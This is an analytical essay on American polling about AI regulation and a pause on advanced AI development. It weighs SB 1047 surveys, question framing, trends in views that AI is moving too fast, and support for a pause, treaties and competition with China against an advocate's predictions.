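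After criticism of its earlier polls on SB 1047, AIPI wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill and is skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a survey of 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September 2024, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Even with Ball's help on the wording, a majority still supported the bill (62%, including 53% of Republicans), while 25% opposed it.

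The lead shrank as the survey went on. Asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. When respondents also read which public figures were on each side, the result was 48% to 33%. Among people who took a side, the supporters' share fell from 71% on the first question to 66% and then 59%. Because the questions differed, these figures do not prove that anyone changed their mind, but they suggest that some of the initial 62% support was weakly held. The survey was also limited because AIPI recruited people through online panels and ran it only in English. The first question put the opponents' case before the supporters', so biological weapons were among the last things people read about before answering. That question also left out the loss of jobs and investment, which had been the Chamber's main argument.

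Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. AIPI's July poll had suggested that a legislator might gain little from such a majority. After twelve questions about the bill, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported it, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against one, and 47% said it would make no difference.

The dispute matters for Elmore's figures because YouGov's reassuring test of wordings in April 2023 included nothing as hostile as the Chamber's question. If a pause became a serious proposal in Congress, voters would often hear that kind of attack, probably from better-funded opponents.

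### Risks without benefits

Another objection is that pollsters ask about the dangers of AI but not about the benefits people would give up. One forum member made this argument in reply to someone (not Elmore) who had written that most people would want to be "very very cautious" about any technology with at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The critic agreed that people would say so in a survey, but thought their answers would be a poor guide to what they would want if they knew more. The critic argued that AI might disempower humanity but might also make people's lives dramatically better, and that people usually weigh a technology's risks against its benefits when deciding whether to adopt it. The critic expected well-informed elites to prefer proceeding cautiously to stopping for many years, and pointed out that governments, after taking expert advice, were pursuing both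 innovation and safety rules.

The critic also doubted that survey answers predict behavior. Many people tell pollsters they are wary of genetically modified food, then eat it without much concern. People may not think hard about an abstract question because their answer has almost no effect on their own lives.

Neither example proves much. Governments may favor innovation because companies lobby them, as Elmore believes, rather than because they have weighed the risks better than the public. People can also eat modified food and want stricter rules for it, since one shopper's refusal would change nothing. Similarly, a person can use a chatbot every day and want companies to stop building more powerful ones. Elmore's pause would leave existing models in use.

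The argument about benefits is easier to test, because some surveys present both sides before asking people to choose. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey of 1,202 adults conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing and the best arguments for and against each proposal, and experts from both sides had reviewed the text. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as health care, hiring and banking, to pass a government test before anyone could use them.

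Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the claim that "being so cautious will hurt innovation", while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. After hearing both sides, 79% supported the test, almost the same as the 81% in a March 2024 survey, and Republicans supported it slightly more than Democrats. Support stayed high even though many respondents accepted that the rule had drawbacks, which is good evidence against the idea that support for regulation depends on hiding them. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9%, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

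The survey also asked about a treaty on autonomous weapons, which differs from the one Elmore wants. After reading arguments on both sides, 74% wanted the United States to work for an international ban on weapons that use AI to fire without human control, with an agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Majorities of 60 to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain an advantage if America held back. Christiano and others have raised much the same worry about a pause in AI development, so it matters that most people could accept the point and still favor a treaty. But a ban on autonomous weapons would not deprive the average voter of anything they hoped to use, whereas a long halt to frontier AI might delay medicines or cheaper services, and the Maryland researchers did not ask whether people would accept that.

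Testing a product before release also lets its developer keep working, and some voters who dislike data centers prefer that to a pause. In October 2026 CNBC asked voters to choose between pausing development of advanced AI and letting companies continue it while Congress works on regulations. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) gives the result for supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55% chose continued development and 27% chose a pause, although more opposed a data center within ten miles of their home (40%) than supported one (29%).

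## Has support lasted, and does it extend to the pause she wants?

Elmore has made two predictions about how American opinion will change. In her January 2024 conversation with The Inside View, she said the polls showed very high support for regulation partly because the questions presented AI as a source of risks, and people tend to reject a new technology they think they don't need. She conceded that advocates were "kind of benefiting from that". She expected the advantage to shrink once people had "a few positive use cases in their lives", because they would like the technology more and be less willing to limit it, even if they still thought the risks mattered more. She called this entanglement, thought it would be especially strong where AI met emotional needs, and gave it as a reason to pause soon.

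In the June 2025 forum thread, she predicted that a pause would become more popular as people grew familiar with the idea. She was replying to Denkenberger, who had argued, following the researcher Carl Shulman, that society may get only one chance at a pause and should save it for when AI is speeding up its own development.

These predictions are compatible, because one is about using AI and the other is about hearing the case for a pause. Someone could rely on a chatbot at work and still come to favor a halt to developing more powerful ones. But the two effects would move poll results in opposite directions, so steady support could mean that neither is happening or that they cancel out.

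### Opinion on the pace of AI

Americans use AI much more than they did in January 2024. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though Pew had changed its question slightly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

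If growing use had made people less willing to limit AI, fewer of them should now complain about its speed. Pollsters asked about this repeatedly in 2026:

- A Fox News poll in January found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults found 63%.
- The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 adult citizens from 9 to 11 May. The result was 71%, as reported in YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026).
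- The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed another 1,604 citizens from 29 May to 1 June. This time the result was 65%, according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026).
- The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64%, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the other answers.

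The table adds the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey for comparison.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
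| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The apparent fall from 71% to 65% within May probably comes from a difference in the answer options. The first poll's results add up to 100%, so it seems to have had no "unsure" option. Among people with a view, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was slightly higher in the second poll.

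Pew's survey is the best match for the Sentience Institute's because both offered a middle answer and left a similar share of people uncertain. The share answering "too fast" rose from 49% in the Sentience Institute's survey to 63% in Pew's. The surveys used different samples and somewhat different wording, so 14 points is a rough measure of the change, but nothing in these polls suggests that the complaint has faded. The 2023 surveys were also open to doubt because they relied on people who had volunteered for online panels. AP-NORC's result is not open to that doubt, because NORC recruits its panel by random sampling.

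Some results are lower. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was commissioned by a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress.

The parties may also be moving apart. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found no clear difference between them on a pause. In the late-May poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, while AP-NORC found 76% and 54% in September. These figures come from different pollsters, so the gap may not have grown that much. But Fortune reported that President Trump has spoken against slowing AI down, and his supporters may be following him. Elmore should worry about this, because the US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, which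 would be very hard to reach without Republicans.

### The same questions, asked again

Repeating a question in the same words gives better evidence of change than comparing similar questions from different firms. YouGov did this with its question about AI causing the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 45% were. Concern stayed about the same over three years in which researchers issued warnings and AI became much more capable.

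Other worries have grown. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac University (2026).

One Gallup (2026) series partly fits Elmore's prediction about use. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years after 2023, as more people tried the technology, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Use may have softened attitudes for a while before something else, perhaps fear for jobs, outweighed the effect.

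### Do people who use AI want fewer limits?

Elmore's prediction was about individuals, and national totals could hide what she predicted if bad news was turning everyone against AI at once. Comparing AI users with non-users is a more direct test. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people to rate AI on a scale from very positive to very negative. Among heavy users, 34% gave a negative answer, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Even among heavy users, negative answers outnumbered positive ones, which made up 23%.

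Elmore expected that a few good experiences would change people's minds about AI, but light users were about as negative as people who never used it, although fewer of them chose "very negative" (23%, against 35% of non-users). The difference between heavy users and everyone else fits her prediction better, but people who already like AI probably use it more, so the difference doesn't show that using AI changed anyone's mind.

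Opinion also differs by age. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. Polls conflict on how young adults view the speed of AI development. In early May, YouGov found that adults under 30 were the least likely to call it too fast, but AP-NORC found more concern among them than among people over 60.

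Using chatbots for emotional support or companionship, which worried Elmore most, is still rare. In Pew's survey, 10% of adults used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Far more adults, 30%, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. These benefits have not yet made the public want AI to develop faster. Her prediction could still come true if millions more people come to depend on AI for company.

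### Support for a pause since 2023

To test whether familiarity makes a pause more popular, a pollster would have to ask the same question about a pause over several years and find out who had heard of the idea. The 2025 and 2026 polls on pausing used new wordings.

From 30 July to 4 August 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked for their view. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favor, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Among those who took a side, 80% were in favor. When YouGov also gave only the supporters' case, in its question of 7 to 11 April 2023, 76% of those who took a side were in favor.

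That suggests support has at least held up. It doesn't show that support has grown, because AI that outperforms humans at most tasks sounds more alarming than the "some kinds of AI development" in YouGov's question. The pause in Verasight's question could also end once Congress passes a law, while Elmore would keep hers until AI is safe.

The Future of Life Institute, which helps fund PauseAI US, has published a survey that comes closer to her demand. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe.

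The institute has an obvious interest in that result, but its survey asked respondents to rate seven possible benefits of AI as capable as human experts, as well as six risks. As many as 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop such AI, and 60% said the same about competing with other countries. Elmore's concession about framing therefore applies less to this survey than to those she cited in 2023.

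However, the respondents' answers about policy were not entirely consistent. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development. Together, the two results imply that at least a third supported both this and an immediate pause, although companies could not keep developing advanced AI during a pause. Some people evidently approved of any cautious proposal they read.

The survey also provides some of the best support for Elmore's prediction about use. Among people who had never used AI tools, or had used them only once or twice, an immediate pause was the second most popular of the approaches offered. Regulation was still the most popular approach among daily users, but a pause was not in their top three, and 39% of them supported unrestricted development.

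Knowledge of AI had a different effect from use. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of AI's current abilities, and high scorers were more likely to favor strong regulation. But their most popular approach was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, and an immediate pause reached the top three only among low scorers. This suggests that better-informed people may prefer testing and licensing to a halt. It doesn't refute Elmore's prediction about familiarity, because learning about AI is not the same as hearing the case for a pause.

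### From slowing to stopping

The next table orders questions from least to most demanding, starting with a simple complaint about speed. It includes a 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

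| What people supported | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The view that AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% |
| Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 80% |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Bryson Gillette, 2025 | nearly three-quarters |
| A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | Verasight, 2025 | 67% |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Bryson Gillette, 2025 | just under two-thirds |
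| Never developing superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 30% |

Support is only slightly lower for a pause than for regulation, but it drops by more than half when the proposal becomes permanent. None of these polls asked about an indefinite global halt. Elmore's demand is open-ended but not permanent, so it belongs between the last two rows.

The Bryson Gillette survey asked how companies should develop superhuman AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at almost every mental task. Thirty percent said "never", and another 34% wanted development only after someone had confirmed that people could control the technology and make it safe. Together they made up 64% of respondents, while only 16% wanted development to go ahead as a normal business or as fast as possible. The condition the 34% chose is very close to Elmore's own, and they chose it from a list that included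 milder answers. This result is better evidence for her position than anything she cited in 2023.

Respondents thought superhuman AI was much further away than AI that matches human experts, so they could still set a strict condition for it without expecting companies to stop anything soon. Elmore's pause, by contrast, would begin at once. Respondents may also have assumed that proving safety would take a few years.

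Support for stopping looks weaker when slowing is an alternative. The headline of CBS News' September 2026 poll report, *Will AI harm humans?*, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Someone who approves of a pause when it is the only proposal may prefer slowing down when a pollster offers both. Most of Trump's MAGA supporters likewise did not choose a pause when CNBC offered regulation as the alternative. Legal enforcement seems to matter too, since 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" when asked in 2023.

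Few Americans accept the most extreme argument for a halt. YouGov reported that in the late-May poll, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed with a statement taken from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Elmore's case doesn't depend on that prediction, since she told The Inside View that making something very powerful without knowing how to control it is bad enough, whether or not it would kill everyone. The public is much closer to her on that point, because about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

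In the same interview, she also said she would be very happy if her work led to a compromise that only slowed development, such as licensing all the hardware. The polls show strong support for such a compromise.

### China and a treaty

Opponents of a pause often argue that China would overtake the United States. In December 2025, Fox News included that argument in a question to registered voters. About eight in ten favored careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). In 2023, the AI Policy Institute had found that 82% favored going "slowly and deliberately", so mentioning China seems to have done little to reduce support for caution.

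But a pause, unlike careful development, cannot continue while China competes. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. AP-NORC found weaker support for competing in 2026, when slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gallup asked about having the lead and AP-NORC asked how much priority the government should give to competing.

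Elmore told The Inside View that the United States should pause whether or not China does. She doesn't think one country can solve the problem alone, but she argues that the leading country must be willing to slow down first to win the others' confidence. The 79% who value an American lead would probably find that hard to accept. They might more readily accept a treaty that bound both countries, since it could preserve the lead.

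Some polling suggests that Americans would share control of AI. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organizations were among the top choices, along with national regulators. Gallup found that 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% alone. But those coalitions would build AI together, and they are unlikely to include China. The closest evidence on a treaty is still the University of Maryland survey, in which 74% favored an international ban on autonomous weapons, a much narrower agreement than the one Elmore wants.

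### Opinion in other countries

A global pause would also need the consent of governments whose citizens may like AI more than Americans do. A commenter on Elmore's September 2023 case for advocacy raised this objection, citing surveys by the polling firm Ipsos that asked people in many countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Americans were among the most pessimistic, and the pessimistic countries hold a fairly small share of the world's population.

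Elmore replied that she was an American writing about advocacy in the United States, which she expected to lead on AI policy. She also said that the Ipsos question differed from one about future danger, and that she herself would say today's products have more benefits than drawbacks. Her second point is a good answer to the use of those surveys, because someone can like current AI and fear what comes next. Another reader noted that European attitudes in the same data were close to American ones and thought support for a pause might be just as high in the European Union.

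Her focus on the United States is enough to defend a campaign for American laws, but not one for a worldwide halt, because American polls cannot show what people elsewhere would accept. She has suggested that public opinion matters less in China, where advocates would need to persuade the government more than the people, and that China might only be trying to keep up with the United States. She added that she was no expert on this.

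The commenter doubted that public opinion would decide how AI is regulated. He expected the United States to have some of the loosest AI regulations in the world despite Americans' pessimism about AI, and thought China was already treating its technology companies more harshly. If he is right, foreign enthusiasm for AI would hinder a treaty less than it seems, and American worry would also do less to bring one about.
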